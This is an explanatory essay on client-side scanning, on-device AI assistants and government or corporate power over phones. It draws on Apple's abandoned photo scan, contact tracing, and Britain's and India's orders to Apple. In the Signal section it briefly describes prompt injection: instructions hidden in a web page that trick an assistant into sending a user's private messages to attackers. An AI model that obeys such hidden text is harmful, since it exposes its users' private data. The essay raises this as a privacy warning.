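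Apple's employees were a further safeguard. They were to judge whether an image showed child abuse, without a copy of the listed images for comparison, so a photo of a dissident should have puzzled them and gone unreported. A government would have had to get a secret entry onto the list and also make Apple tell its reviewers to report that kind of image. That would be hard to do in secret, particularly at a company with many employees who might talk. It would be much easier for a government that can pass a law and openly order Apple to obey.

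Abelson and colleagues also claim that determined criminals could evade scanning, for instance by altering images or switching to an app that doesn't scan. A system that works badly against organised criminals could still work well for the mass surveillance they warn about, because evasion takes effort and some knowledge of what the scanner is looking for. Someone who shares a political joke, unaware that it is on a list, has no reason to try.

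We can't tell from this how likely a government is to expand a scan introduced to detect child abuse. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical experts in British intelligence, have argued that safeguards can keep such scans narrow.

### The phone's owner pays for the search

Democratic countries protect people from the state partly by making searches expensive, according to Abelson and colleagues. To tap someone's phone, American police must complete an onerous warrant application and then avoid recording conversations unrelated to the crime. The average US wiretap in 2020 cost $119,000. Tapping a million people at that price would cost $119 billion, so police have to choose whose phones to tap.

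With client-side scanning, the phone's owner has already bought the processor and pays for the electricity, and the maker already has a system for sending out updates. Once someone has written the scanner, it costs the state almost nothing to search another phone or add another target to the list. Abelson and colleagues say this offers surveillance "economies of scale". These savings would remove the main protection that local processing gives to people whom no government would pay to watch individually.

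Phones can't do all the work, though. A server can compare material across millions of accounts, as spam filters do, and can run models too large for a phone. People also have to review the results, and Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators when Abelson and colleagues were writing. Messaging services carry many billions of messages a day, so false alarms would add to the moderators' work.

The cost of a scan therefore depends on what happens after a match. A police force that needs evidence for a trial has to pay people to check each report. A government that wants to frighten its critics, or to keep a list of people to question at the airport, can skip most of the checking and accept the errors. Cheap scanning may help that government more than it helps a police force with strict rules of evidence.

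### Signal's warning about AI assistants

Signal, a nonprofit that runs an encrypted messaging app, is worried about the AI assistants that device makers are already building into operating systems for their own reasons. Phones normally keep apps apart, so that a game can't read someone's messages. These assistants can cross that barrier because they have to see what is in other apps to be useful.

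Signal first acted against Microsoft's Recall by marking its own window as copyright-protected content, like a film, so that Recall's snapshots of it came out blank. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Signal did this because Microsoft gave app developers no simple way to opt out. The post also warns that a model isn't secure just because it runs on the user's own computer. With the right permissions, it could search the user's files and build a detailed profile for advertisers.

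Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has since extended the warning to assistants that act for their users. Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, reports her view that an assistant with access to someone's Signal messages gives attackers a way in. Criminals or spy agencies could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page that trick the assistant into sending them private data. This requires no cooperation from the device maker.

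In June 2026 Whittaker discussed a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that the Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping after following their family group chats. The assistant would need access to the user's credit card, browser, calendar and Signal messages, which Whittaker called "a kind of a backdoor". The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* also reports her concern that assistants would create databases of people's entire lives that both hackers and governments would want.

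By November 2026, Google and Apple had both released assistants that can read a phone's screen. Google calls its feature Intelligent Screen Context, and Apple's names for its version include Onscreen Awareness (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its app on iOS 27, and on Android when Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen. The block is on by default.

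Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, admits that Signal's block on AI assistants is incomplete. An assistant might still get messages from files stored on the phone, and Signal has not been able to offer the same protection on Apple's computers. If one person in a conversation turns the block off, the assistant on that person's phone may read everyone's messages. Whittaker wants device makers to give developers a simple way to keep assistants out of an app, and to document what the assistants do with the data they read. Without that documentation, Signal's developers have spent months examining phones to find out, and it is hard for anyone else to judge how much the assistants keep.

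Whittaker describes an opening that governments could use, but not a case in which one has used it. Unlike a scanner, an assistant reads messages to answer its owner's requests, with no list of targets from the police and no instruction to report its owner.

### What a government would still need

An assistant that reads the screen nevertheless does some of the hardest parts of a scan, getting readable text from other apps and interpreting it. The table lists what recent phones can do and what someone would still have to decide before a state could use them to search a population.

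| Part of the search | What recent phones already have | Further decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private content | Assistants that can read other apps' screens | To read it without a request from the owner |
| Judging the content | Classifiers and small language models | To look for something that an outsider has chosen |
| Covering everyone | Automatic updates | To install the scanner widely and stop owners from turning it off |
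| Reporting a match | An internet connection | To send the result to a company or the police |
| Acting on the report | Nothing | To pay for human review or act without it |

Apple's products are good evidence that these decisions don't follow from the technology. On the day it announced the iCloud Photos plan, Apple also announced a classifier that would look for nudity in pictures children sent or received in Messages. The classifier ran on the phone and reported nothing to Apple or the police. As announced, it would warn the child, and it could notify the parents of a child under 13 if they had opted in and the child went ahead after the warning. Apple removed the parental notification before releasing the feature in December 2021. By 2023 Apple had abandoned the iCloud Photos scan, which would have reported to the authorities, but had turned the classifier on by default for all child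 accounts, extended it to video and let other companies' apps use the technology.

The same history also shows that much of a scanner can be in place before anyone decides to use it to report people to the police. The nudity classifier analyzes pictures from private conversations and can flag images that no one has catalogued. Apple's original design would also have let it notify someone other than the phone's user. Sending that notification to the police would take far less engineering than building the classifier did.

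The number of decisions a government would need to repurpose a scanning system depends on the system's design. To use Apple's 2021 system to find everyone who had a particular protest poster, a government would need to get the poster's hash onto the lists of two organisations under different governments, or make Apple drop that rule. One poster would give only one match, so Apple would also have to lower the threshold from 30 matches and give its reviewers new instructions. People who had turned off iCloud Photos would escape detection unless Apple extended the scan to photos that stayed on the phone. Apple could make each of these changes, but only in an operating system that it distributes worldwide and that outside researchers inspect.

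A scanner built around a language model might need fewer changes. A written instruction could define its target, such as a request to report anyone who is organising a strike, so nobody would have to collect images or train a new classifier. Apple's arrangement of two separate lists would offer little protection, because the scanner would have no list of known items to compare.

Existing law can limit device searches or make them easier. Abelson and colleagues write that bulk surveillance of the content of domestic communications would violate the US Constitution, and that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids bulk surveillance without a warrant or suspicion. But they also write that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws in 2021 that could force companies to redirect scanning tools they had built. A company without a scanner can dispute whether such a law requires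 it to build one, but a company that already runs one has less room to object because the government is asking it only to change the target. It is less clear whether an AI assistant built to help the phone's owner would count as a scanning tool under these laws.

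## The case that on-device checks can be kept narrow

Some technical experts accept that a phone can scan private messages for illegal or dangerous content, but deny that such scanning must spread to other targets. Some of them would let a phone report its owner in limited cases if outsiders can verify what it scans for, while others would allow scans for almost anything the owner wants, as long as the phone shares the results only with the owner.

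### The harms that Levy and Robinson start from

Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, argue that the dispute over Apple's plan concentrated on offenders who exchange known images and missed most of the problem. Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the centre belongs. They were not setting out government policy. They divide online child sexual abuse into seven kinds:

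1. Children voluntarily send each other nude pictures.
2. People share abuse images in outrage or as a joke, and the images go viral.
3. Offenders exchange images.
4. Offenders groom children, often by posing as children themselves.
5. Offenders encourage and advise each other one to one.
6. Offenders do the same in groups.
7. Offenders pay to watch and direct live abuse.

The objection that criminals would evade on-device scanning is much weaker for grooming than for the exchange of abuse images. Offenders who exchange images may install an altered app that never reports them. A child who is being groomed has no reason to tamper with the app, so the check still runs on the child's phone even if the adult has disabled it on their own.

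US companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million reports in 2021, but Levy and Robinson warn against using that number to measure the harm. One viral video produced about 3 million reports, mostly because outraged people shared it to help identify the child. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports that year and sent 20,038 on to investigators. Company reports contributed to over 6,500 arrests or voluntary police interviews and helped protect over 8,700 children. The available data could not show how many convictions depended on a particular report.

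### What the phone would do

In the main example, an adult grooms a child on an encrypted service. A language model on the child's phone checks for signs of grooming. If it finds any, it warns the child and suggests reporting the conversation. Nothing leaves the phone unless the child agrees. If the child is about to send a nude picture, a classifier triggers another warning. If the adult turns to threats, the phone stops the conversation unless the child chooses to continue.

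If the adult sent an abuse image that was already on a list, the phone would bypass the child's choice, end the conversation and automatically send the conversation to the company's moderators. Levy and Robinson think this is justified because the match is very reliable and the danger is imminent. They also note that many children don't report abuse, because they are ashamed or afraid, or don't yet realise what is happening.

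They consider several ways to carry out the check:

| Design | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The phone computes an image's code and compares it with a list on the phone | Nothing leaves the phone unless there is a match | Offenders can study the method and the list |
| The phone computes the code and a server compares it | The list stays secret | The server sees a code for every image and could learn which known images people share |
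| The phone and a server do the calculation jointly | The phone never sees the list, and the server learns almost nothing about the image | In 2022 this was too slow for perceptual hashes |
| Several servers each receive an encrypted share of the image | No server sees the image, and the phone never sees the matching method | Messages may take longer to send |
| A classifier on the phone judges the image | It can find new images | It makes more mistakes than a list |

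The design chosen for the grooming example uses several servers. The messaging company would learn that an account had sent a listed image, but not which image. The child protection organisations that keep the list would learn which image someone had sent, but not who sent it. Only the later report to moderators would link the account to the image.

Their second example, viral sharing, needs even less reporting. They suggest that encrypted services might not need to match images against a list if they limit forwarding and use classifiers that prompt people to report what they receive. In both examples, most of the protection comes from checks that inform only the phone's user.

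Automatic reporting matters most when offenders exchange images, because nobody in the conversation is likely to complain. But Levy and Robinson also expect people to tamper with the scanner in these cases. They argue that scanning could still catch less skilled offenders before they go on to worse crimes. That is plausible, but the expected tampering still makes the case for automatic reporting weaker than the case for warning a child.

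### Safeguards against a wider search

Levy and Robinson take seriously the danger that someone will add other material to the list. A government might pressure the people who keep it, or one of those people might be an offender. A regulator responsible for more than child safety might add terrorist images, legally but in secret.

Levy and Robinson's first safeguard is human review. After a match, a moderator at the company looks at the image, then NCMEC does, and then the national police decide whether to act. If NCMEC itself had added a cat picture to the list, the company's moderator should notice that the matched images showed cats. A few companies skip their own review and report matches directly, which Levy and Robinson find strange.

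Moderators should rarely see false matches. Levy and Robinson cite large private tests in which PhotoDNA wrongly matched about one image in 50 billion. But nobody was trying to fool it in those tests, and Levy and Robinson accept that people can construct innocent images that match.

The second safeguard is a public fingerprint of the list, made with a structure called a Merkle tree. A program computes a code for each image, combines the codes in pairs, computes a new code for each pair, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. Changing any image changes the final code. The organisations that keep the list would publish that code, and a search would fail if the list no longer produced it.

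The fingerprint can show that a list has not changed since its publication, but not what the list contains. Levy and Robinson therefore propose that the child protection organisations agree on one list and audit each other's copies, probably by checking random samples. Every search could also require several organisations to take part. The law currently prevents outside audits, but Levy and Robinson expect governments could fix this fairly easily. They concede in a footnote that the public would still have to trust the child protection organisations to some extent.

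These safeguards work best against secret tampering. Levy and Robinson say they know of no oppressive government whose laws could force a foreign charity to add an image. But such a government could instead order the company to use a second list as a condition of selling phones in the country.

Levy and Robinson still deny that these risks rule out scanning in every setting. Antivirus programs and fraud detectors already inspect people's data on their own devices, and some can incriminate the user. Makers of operating systems and antivirus software have more access to a device than a messaging app would need. Levy and Robinson argue that if society can manage those risks, it may be able to manage the risk from a messaging app's scanner. They want engineers to assess each scanner on the service that would use it, because a design that is dangerous on one service may be acceptable on another.

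This is a reasonable objection to the claim that all scanning is unsafe. It doesn't show that any existing scanner is safe, and Levy and Robinson say their paper is not a rigorous security analysis. The comparison with antivirus software is also incomplete, because people usually install such software to protect themselves and can remove it.

### Checks that tell nobody else

Security engineer Alec Muffett proposes a stricter limit in *Important Note*. He asks whether a feature leaks "even one bit of data" to a third party (the company that runs the service) or a fourth party (someone such as the police). A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a phone that sent only "match" or "no match" would fail this test.

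He also asks whom the software works for. Spell-checking serves the user, so he rates it green. Amber features serve the company, for example by detecting fraud from records of who contacts whom, and users who dislike them can go elsewhere. Red features expose private messages or serve the state, and users often can't avoid them. A feature can turn red when the law makes it compulsory, even if it works as before. This is relevant to Britain's plan for nudity filters.

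Google's scam-call warning tested this distinction in May 2024. Google demonstrated an AI model that runs on the phone, listens to a call and alerts the owner if, for instance, a supposed bank employee demands an urgent transfer. *Google's call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* (Lomas, 2024) reported fears that building such scanning into phones would lead to centralised censorship. *More on Google listening to phone calls*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, warned that governments or courts could order Google to listen for other things, such as the word "abortion", and report them. It also argued that the feature would blur the line between strict wiretapping laws and looser laws on computer data.

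Nadim Kobeissi's *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024) argued that phones and computers had scanned their owners' content for years. Apple's software sorts photos by face, and its spam filter reads email. Kobeissi had lobbied against Apple's iCloud Photos plan because Apple designed it from the start to report people. He saw no such danger in a model that kept its results on the phone.

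Kobeissi also answered three experts quoted in the article. Matthew Green had imagined a future in which people must attach a cryptographic proof to their data before a service will carry it. Kobeissi dismissed this as speculation. He found Lukasz Olejnik's and Michael Veale's worries about later misuse "somewhat reasonable", but wanted evidence that Google or anyone else planned such misuse.

Google released the feature to some American testers later that year. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, it is off by default, never runs on calls with the owner's contacts, and beeps so both people know it is on. Google (2024) promises that no audio or transcript is stored, sent anywhere or retrievable after the call. The promise does not mention whether the phone keeps or sends a record that a warning appeared. Muffett approves of the feature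 only if no "logs or other records or cues" leave the phone, so even a daily count of warnings sent to Google could fail his test.

| Check | What others learn | Result under Muffett's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google's scam-call warning | No audio or transcript, according to Google | Passes if the phone also sends no record of its warnings |
| Nudity filter that only blurs a picture | Nothing | Passes |
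| Filter that reports a match | At least that a match occurred | Fails |

Google's similar check for text messages is on by default for senders who are not in the owner's contacts. If it finds a likely scam, the owner can dismiss the warning or report the sender. Reporting shares the sender's details and recent messages with Google and phone carriers. This still seems compatible with Muffett's principle, because the owner decides whether to send anything.

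Checks that keep their results private are common in research. *SoK* (2023), Scheffler and Mayer's survey of ways to moderate encrypted content, finds that, excluding systems that filter network traffic, 88 percent of the designs it could classify offered "full client privacy". It puts Apple's nudity warnings for children in this group.

Levy and Robinson reject judging a safety system by whether it leaks a single bit. They have a point, since the number of bits doesn't measure harm. A crash report may contain thousands of bits and hurt nobody, while one bit saying that someone has an illegal image can bring the police to their door. But Muffett's test is easy to apply, whereas the fuller framework Levy and Robinson wanted did not yet exist. Muffett's test also distinguishes Google's warning from Apple's abandoned scan, for a reason most phone owners would understand.

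Muffett has a political reason for insisting on the difference. He warns that if privacy campaigners call every local check client-side scanning, they help those who want such checks to send reports to the police. A child-safety advocate had already cited WhatsApp's on-phone check for suspicious links as evidence that scanning was under way.

### Updates and silence

The leak test's main weakness is that it applies to only one version of the software. The next update can add a reporting channel to a filter that lacks one. Muffett acknowledges that governments could demand that Google add one and says people should be ready to resist.

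Banning scam warnings would not remove the risk, because a device maker could also add a reporting channel to a non-safety feature, such as photo search or a keyboard. But a scam warning gives the maker a tested way to follow live calls and judge what people mean.

Outsiders might notice the change. Levy and Robinson argue that automatic reporting would be useless for secretly targeting a chosen person, because researchers who took the app apart would soon find it. They also admit that a company controlling both an app and its servers could gain access to messages without users easily noticing. Researchers have a better chance of finding a channel on everyone's phone than one sent to a few people.

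Once a reporting channel exists, even a phone that never sends a report reveals information. *When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) points out that if a scanner works and the police receive no report, they learn that it probably found nothing on that phone. According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), Apple's 2021 plan would have revealed to the server when an account was "not flagged".

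When a scanner reports nothing, how much the police learn about the phone's owner depends on how common the targeted material is. Suppose a share *p* of people have the material, and the scanner finds it on a share *d* of their phones and never flags anyone else. The chance that an unreported person has the material is then *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If one person in 10,000 has it and the scanner catches 90 percent of them, the chance for an unreported person falls to about one in 100,000. The police learn little about any one person because almost everyone did not have the material to begin with.

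Suppose the target is a protest poster that 30 percent of people have on their phones. If the same scanner reports nothing about a person, the chance that they have the poster falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent. The government can now sort the population into people who have the poster and people who almost certainly don't. A filter with no reporting channel sends nothing whatever it finds, so the government learns nothing from its silence. This supports Muffett's distinction, and it means that a reporting scanner reveals more about innocent people as its list grows to include more ordinary material.

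Balsa and Shvartzshnaider base their objection on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information should be judged by the norms of the setting where it happens. They argue that a reporting scanner breaks the norm that police need a warrant, because police learn something about everyone, including the people it doesn't report.

They call this a prima facie violation, meaning it needs a justification but might have one. The next step in the theory is to ask whose interests the new arrangement serves, which values it affects and whether it advances the purposes of the setting. Someone who thinks protecting children justifies the scan can accept everything they say about silence and still support the scan.

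### What a proof about a list can establish

Cryptographers have tried to make reporting scanners easier to trust. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols that allow three kinds of public check on scanners that compare images with a secret list.

The first shows that outside groups have approved the list. It uses threshold signatures, in which several groups each hold part of a signing key and a minimum number must cooperate to sign. If there were five groups and a minimum of three, a company that persuaded two of them to add a political image still could not produce a valid signature.

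The second proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list, without revealing what is on it. A newspaper could ask about a famous protest photo, but it would have to know which photo to ask about, so the answer could not rule out every political image.

The third makes sure that people eventually learn if the scanner exposed their innocent images. The notice is delayed so that police could investigate real matches before suspects found out. People can complain about mistakes once they are notified, but by then someone else may have seen the images.

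*SoK* also describes a proposal by Bartusek and colleagues that can prove a list contains no more than a set number of items. This would stop a company from quietly turning a short list into a catalogue of everything people share. But a government interested in one banned leader would need only a short list.

*SoK* examined 82 designs that required users to rely on a promise or on secret information held by the server, and found only four with a concrete way to check that promise or information. The newer proofs would be a real improvement on Apple's 2021 plan, particularly in protecting against secret additions to the list.

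None of them can prove why the groups approved an image. A valid signature looks the same whether the groups examined every picture carefully, trusted a colleague or gave in to a threat. If a new law required them to include extremist propaganda, they could sign the longer list and every phone would accept it. Scheffler and colleagues write that technology alone cannot fully resolve whether the list can be trusted.

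*crypto in context*, which proposes bringing social and ethical questions into the analysis of cryptographic systems, notes that critics largely accepted Apple's security proofs but still objected to its plan.

Proofs about lists are also of little use for the language model that Levy and Robinson would put on a child's phone, because it has no list of forbidden messages. A company could publish a fingerprint of the model to show that everyone had the same one, but outsiders would have to test it on sample conversations to find out what it flags. They could miss a target they hadn't thought to include.

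## The case that power passes to the companies that control the devices

Independent audits may limit what a scanner looks for, but the device maker still decides whether to install it and what the next update changes. Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, and the computer scientists Seda Gürses and Carmela Troncoso think privacy debates pay too little attention to this power. They favour keeping data on people's own devices, but warn that a company that decides what code runs on a billion phones can gain power over users, other businesses and governments without seeing anyone's data.

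### How control can concentrate while data stays on the device

Suppose a company wants to know how many people in a city are looking for work. It could collect everyone's messages and search them, or it could have each phone check its owner's messages and send back a yes or no, with enough random error to hide any one person's answer. The second method protects individuals much better, but in both cases the company alone chooses the question and learns roughly the same total.

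Veale wrote in the Guardian in July 2020 that whoever coordinates millions or billions of computers gains "monopolistic power to analyse or shape communities or countries", even if nobody's data leaves their phone. Twitter user axbom posted the passage.

*The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption and methods for analysing data without collecting it. The paper examines Sidewalk, a network that Amazon created in 2021 by updating the Echo speakers and Ring devices in its customers' homes. The update made these devices share part of their owners' internet connection with other companies' gadgets. Encryption hid some of the data passing through, which helped Amazon head off objections.

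Amazon's Sidewalk network now covers 90 percent of the US population. Manufacturers that want to use it have to adapt their hardware, software and factory lines to Amazon's requirements and connect their products to Amazon's cloud. These findings come from a study based on documents and nine interviews, eight of them with people at companies that had adopted Sidewalk. Only 16 companies had done so, so the interviews cover adopters well but don't explain much about why other companies stayed away. The study examines Amazon's power over businesses, so its relevance to governments is indirect.

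Apple's advertising rules are another of the paper's examples. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps. It offered advertisers an alternative that did some processing on the phone and gave them delayed, anonymised reports. Apple's own advertising business kept access to more detailed data. Apple's share of the advertising market tripled, and competition authorities in several countries opened investigations.

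Device makers could update phones long before local processing, but the Sidewalk study suggests that local processing still adds to their power. Customers and regulators would resist a company that tried to collect everyone's data, and keeping the data local removes much of that resistance. The company can then use people's devices in ways that customers and regulators might otherwise have stopped. Troncoso, cited by van Gend and colleagues, makes the related technical point that many systems that keep data on separate devices still rely on a central party to manage the network or establish trust.

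### Contact tracing

COVID-19 contact tracing is the best historical test of this argument, because governments and device makers openly disagreed about where the same data should go. In spring 2020, health authorities wanted phones to record who had been near whom, so that an app could warn people exposed to the virus. Phones would broadcast short codes over Bluetooth and store the codes from nearby phones. The main designs differed in what happened to these codes next.

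| | Central matching | Matching on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the codes | A server, which can link each code to a user | Each phone |
| What a person who tests positive uploads | The codes their phone received from others | The keys that produced their own phone's codes |
| Who looks for contacts | The server | Every phone |
| What the authority can learn | Who met whom, including people who never tested positive | Which keys belong to infected people, but not whom they met |

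Troncoso led the group that designed DP-3T, a protocol for matching contacts on phones, and Gürses and Veale also worked on it. Apple and Google adopted a very similar method. Each phone creates a new secret key every day and uses it to generate random-looking codes. A phone that changed its code every 15 minutes would broadcast 96 a day, and anyone with that day's key could regenerate them all. When someone tests positive and agrees to share the result, their phone uploads its recent keys. Other phones download the keys, regenerate the codes and check whether they have stored any of them. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner.

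Britain at first chose central matching and argued that users' data would reach the server only with their permission. UK Human Rights Blog's *Contact tracing* (2020) reports Veale's reply that other people provide data about you in such a system. An infected person's upload would reveal to the server whom they had met, whether or not those people agreed.

Neither design could work reliably without Apple and Google, whose systems ran 99 percent of smartphones in the countries concerned. To protect privacy and battery life, both companies restricted apps' use of Bluetooth in the background. Rather than lift the restriction for health apps, they built matching into their operating systems and let health authorities' apps connect to it. *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020) suggests they may have wanted to avoid having to open Bluetooth to every government's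 app, however intrusive.

France asked Apple to relax its restrictions, and Apple refused, according to Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps*. The French government kept its own central system anyway. In a test on the Isle of Wight, Britain's app recognised 75 percent of nearby Android phones but only 4 percent of iPhones, the BBC reported. Britain switched to the Apple and Google system in June 2020.

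Even governments that accepted the framework had limited control over it. The first version gave apps only a summary of each exposure and did not let them add up a person's exposure over a day, which epidemiologists in several countries wanted to do. Apps in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia had to work around this, which delayed some warnings by up to eight hours until a later version fixed the problem. The designers of DP-3T, quoted by van Gend and colleagues, complained that the framework "strongly limited the design choices of app developers". In April 2021 Apple and Google rejected an update to the NHS app because it broke their privacy terms. spiked's *How privacy activists sold our sovereignty* (2021) blamed privacy campaigners for helping give two American companies a veto over British health policy.

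Singapore shows why the campaigners wanted to keep the data from governments. Its app, TraceTogether, used central matching, and the government had said it would use the data only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already sought it in a murder case. Parliament then limited such use to seven categories of serious crime. Under the Apple and Google design, police who seized a phone would have found codes from other phones, but no server could have matched those codes to names.

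Veale, Gürses and Troncoso therefore got the design they wanted, and it protected people from the kind of access that police had in Singapore. In May 2020 Veale told the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2020) that contact tracing would need a degree of trust that centralised systems could not provide. He later objected that two companies, which voters could not remove, had settled a question of public health policy.

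Techdirt defends the companies' decision by arguing that they operate almost everywhere and need rules that hold up under the worst governments. If Apple had lifted its restriction for the French health ministry, it would have found it harder to refuse the same request from a dictatorship. This is an advantage of having a device maker set one rule for the whole world, but only if the maker chooses a good rule and keeps it.

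The case supports the limited conclusions that local storage can keep a state from building a central record, and that the company that controls the operating system can make the choice between local and central storage for the state. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government could have forced the companies to cooperate, because Britain and France negotiated with Apple but never legally required it to open Bluetooth to their apps. Refusing was also easy for Apple, since many privacy experts supported it. Singapore and Europe differ in their laws and politics as well as in app design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the design.

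*A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* argues that recording contacts in the operating system, rather than in an app that people can delete, creates a dormant capacity for mass surveillance. The paper warns that the companies or a government could use this capacity later, but it does not claim that anyone has.

### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the notice covered Apple users worldwide and required Apple to remove encryption where this was "reasonably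 practicable".

Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users the next month. Apple lists ten kinds of data that can no longer have this protection in Britain, including phone backups, photos, notes and voice memos. Passwords, health data and iMessage conversations remain end-to-end encrypted. Apple cannot turn the setting off remotely for existing users, so it plans to require them to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. It had not set a deadline as of November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

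Computer Weekly says Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection rather than comply. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that withdrawing it seems to have been a way of complying. Both descriptions are fair, because Apple did not build a secret way into the setting, but police with a warrant can get the data of British users who would otherwise have put it out of Apple's reach.

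Britain had less success with its demand for worldwide access. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. By October 2025 the British government had reportedly replaced the demand with one limited to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about secret surveillance powers, then dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed.

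In August 2026, Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case before the tribunal, announced that Apple had challenged the government's powers again that year. The government had refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed, claiming that confirmation would damage national security. The tribunal rejected that claim in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), published on 19 November, and stated that Apple had received a notice. It did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027.

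Apple argues, among other things, that the act does not let the government regulate the security services a company offers. If the tribunal disagrees, the ruling could affect on-device AI. Google's plan to encrypt an AI assistant's stored memory, for example, depends on only the user's devices holding the keys. A government that can stop Apple from offering this arrangement for photos might be able to stop Google from offering it for an assistant.

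The British government says it is only asking Apple to maintain help the company has given for years, and that elected governments and judges should make decisions about public safety. Critics of Apple and Google made a similar argument about contact tracing. Someone who objects to companies overruling a health ministry needs a further reason to object when a government overrules Apple. One such reason is that the British order was secret, so voters could not judge a decision that the government refused to admit it had made.

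### India's order to preinstall an app

In late November 2025, India's telecommunications department gave phone makers 90 days to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting fraud and blocking stolen phones. They also had to prevent its functions from being disabled or restricted, and add it to unsold phones through software updates. Reuters reported that Apple did not plan to comply and would tell the government that it did not accept such requirements in any country. Opposition politicians and privacy groups also objected. On 3 December the government withdrew the order and made the app optional.

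Apple gave way to a different Indian demand in October 2026, when it removed Bitchat from its Indian app store after a government order. Kapoor (2026) reports the removal in *Apple removes Bitchat from India App Store after MeitY order*, relying on an email from Apple that Bitchat's creator, Jack Dorsey, made public. Bitchat sends messages directly between nearby phones over Bluetooth, so the government had no central server to block or search. But Apple still controlled whether Indian iPhone owners could get the app from its store. This fits Veale's argument well, because removing the central server from a messaging system still left a company that a state could command.

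### Apple's AI in China

China requires companies to get approval before they offer generative AI to the public, and the approved systems must follow its rules on political content. Apple released its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in other countries in 2024 but not in mainland China. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple hoped to offer them there by running its own models on iPhones sold in China and using software from the Chinese company Alibaba to filter out material the government objected to.

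Approval took more than another year. Regulators cleared the service in July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026), which names Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's expected partners. In October, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Alibaba's models had clearance but the service still had not launched. Apple planned to release it in December with iOS 27.3, according to *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (TechNode, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. It is unclear whether Alibaba's software will filter Apple's models, as first reported, or whether Alibaba's models will replace them.

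A filter like this censors the AI but doesn't monitor users unless it can also pass on what they ask, and none of these reports describes that ability. The arrangement would still let a company under Chinese jurisdiction help decide what the phone's AI may say, even offline, and a later update could make the phone report forbidden questions.

### Does the outcome depend on markets and courts?

A simple prediction is that a device maker obeys a state when it needs that state's market and cannot rely on its courts. SCL's *contact tracing the implications of big tech power* similarly argues that authoritarian governments have more bargaining power than democratic ones because they can credibly threaten to ban a company's products. A democracy mostly relies on fines and taxes, which the company can treat as a cost of doing business.

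| Demand | What Apple did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: access to encrypted iCloud data | Withdrew the setting in Britain and went to court | The tribunal has confirmed the order but not ruled on its legality |
| India: preinstall a government app | Reportedly refused | The government withdrew the order in December 2025 |
| China: AI that follows the state's content rules | Reportedly agreed to work with Chinese companies | Regulators have approved the service, and Apple reportedly plans a December launch |

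China fits the prediction best. It is one of Apple's largest markets and a centre of its manufacturing, and Apple has little chance of beating the government in a Chinese court. Apple kept its AI features out of the country for about two years rather than launch without approval, and then took on local partners.

India fits less well. Apple had been moving iPhone production there and wanted to sell more phones, which should have made it cautious about defying the government. Yet it reportedly refused the preinstallation order, and the government dropped the order within days, before any court had ruled. Public opposition probably mattered more than the market or the courts. Apple removed Bitchat from its Indian store less than a year later, which suggests that the type of demand matters too. Removing an app from one national store is easy and doesn't change the operating system. The preinstallation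 order would have required Apple to build the government's app into the operating system, and other governments could then have asked for the same.

In Britain, pressure from Washington seems to have narrowed the order more than the tribunal did. An American company's dependence on the United States can therefore protect its users abroad from foreign governments, as long as American officials object. The British courts have so far given Apple a public hearing and an official admission that the order exists, but British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection.

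In Britain, Apple was also able to remove an optional setting and go on selling iPhones. It would have no such option if a law required a scanner on every phone. It would have to install the scanner, win in court or stop selling phones in that country, so its dependence on the market would matter much more than it did in the dispute over iCloud.

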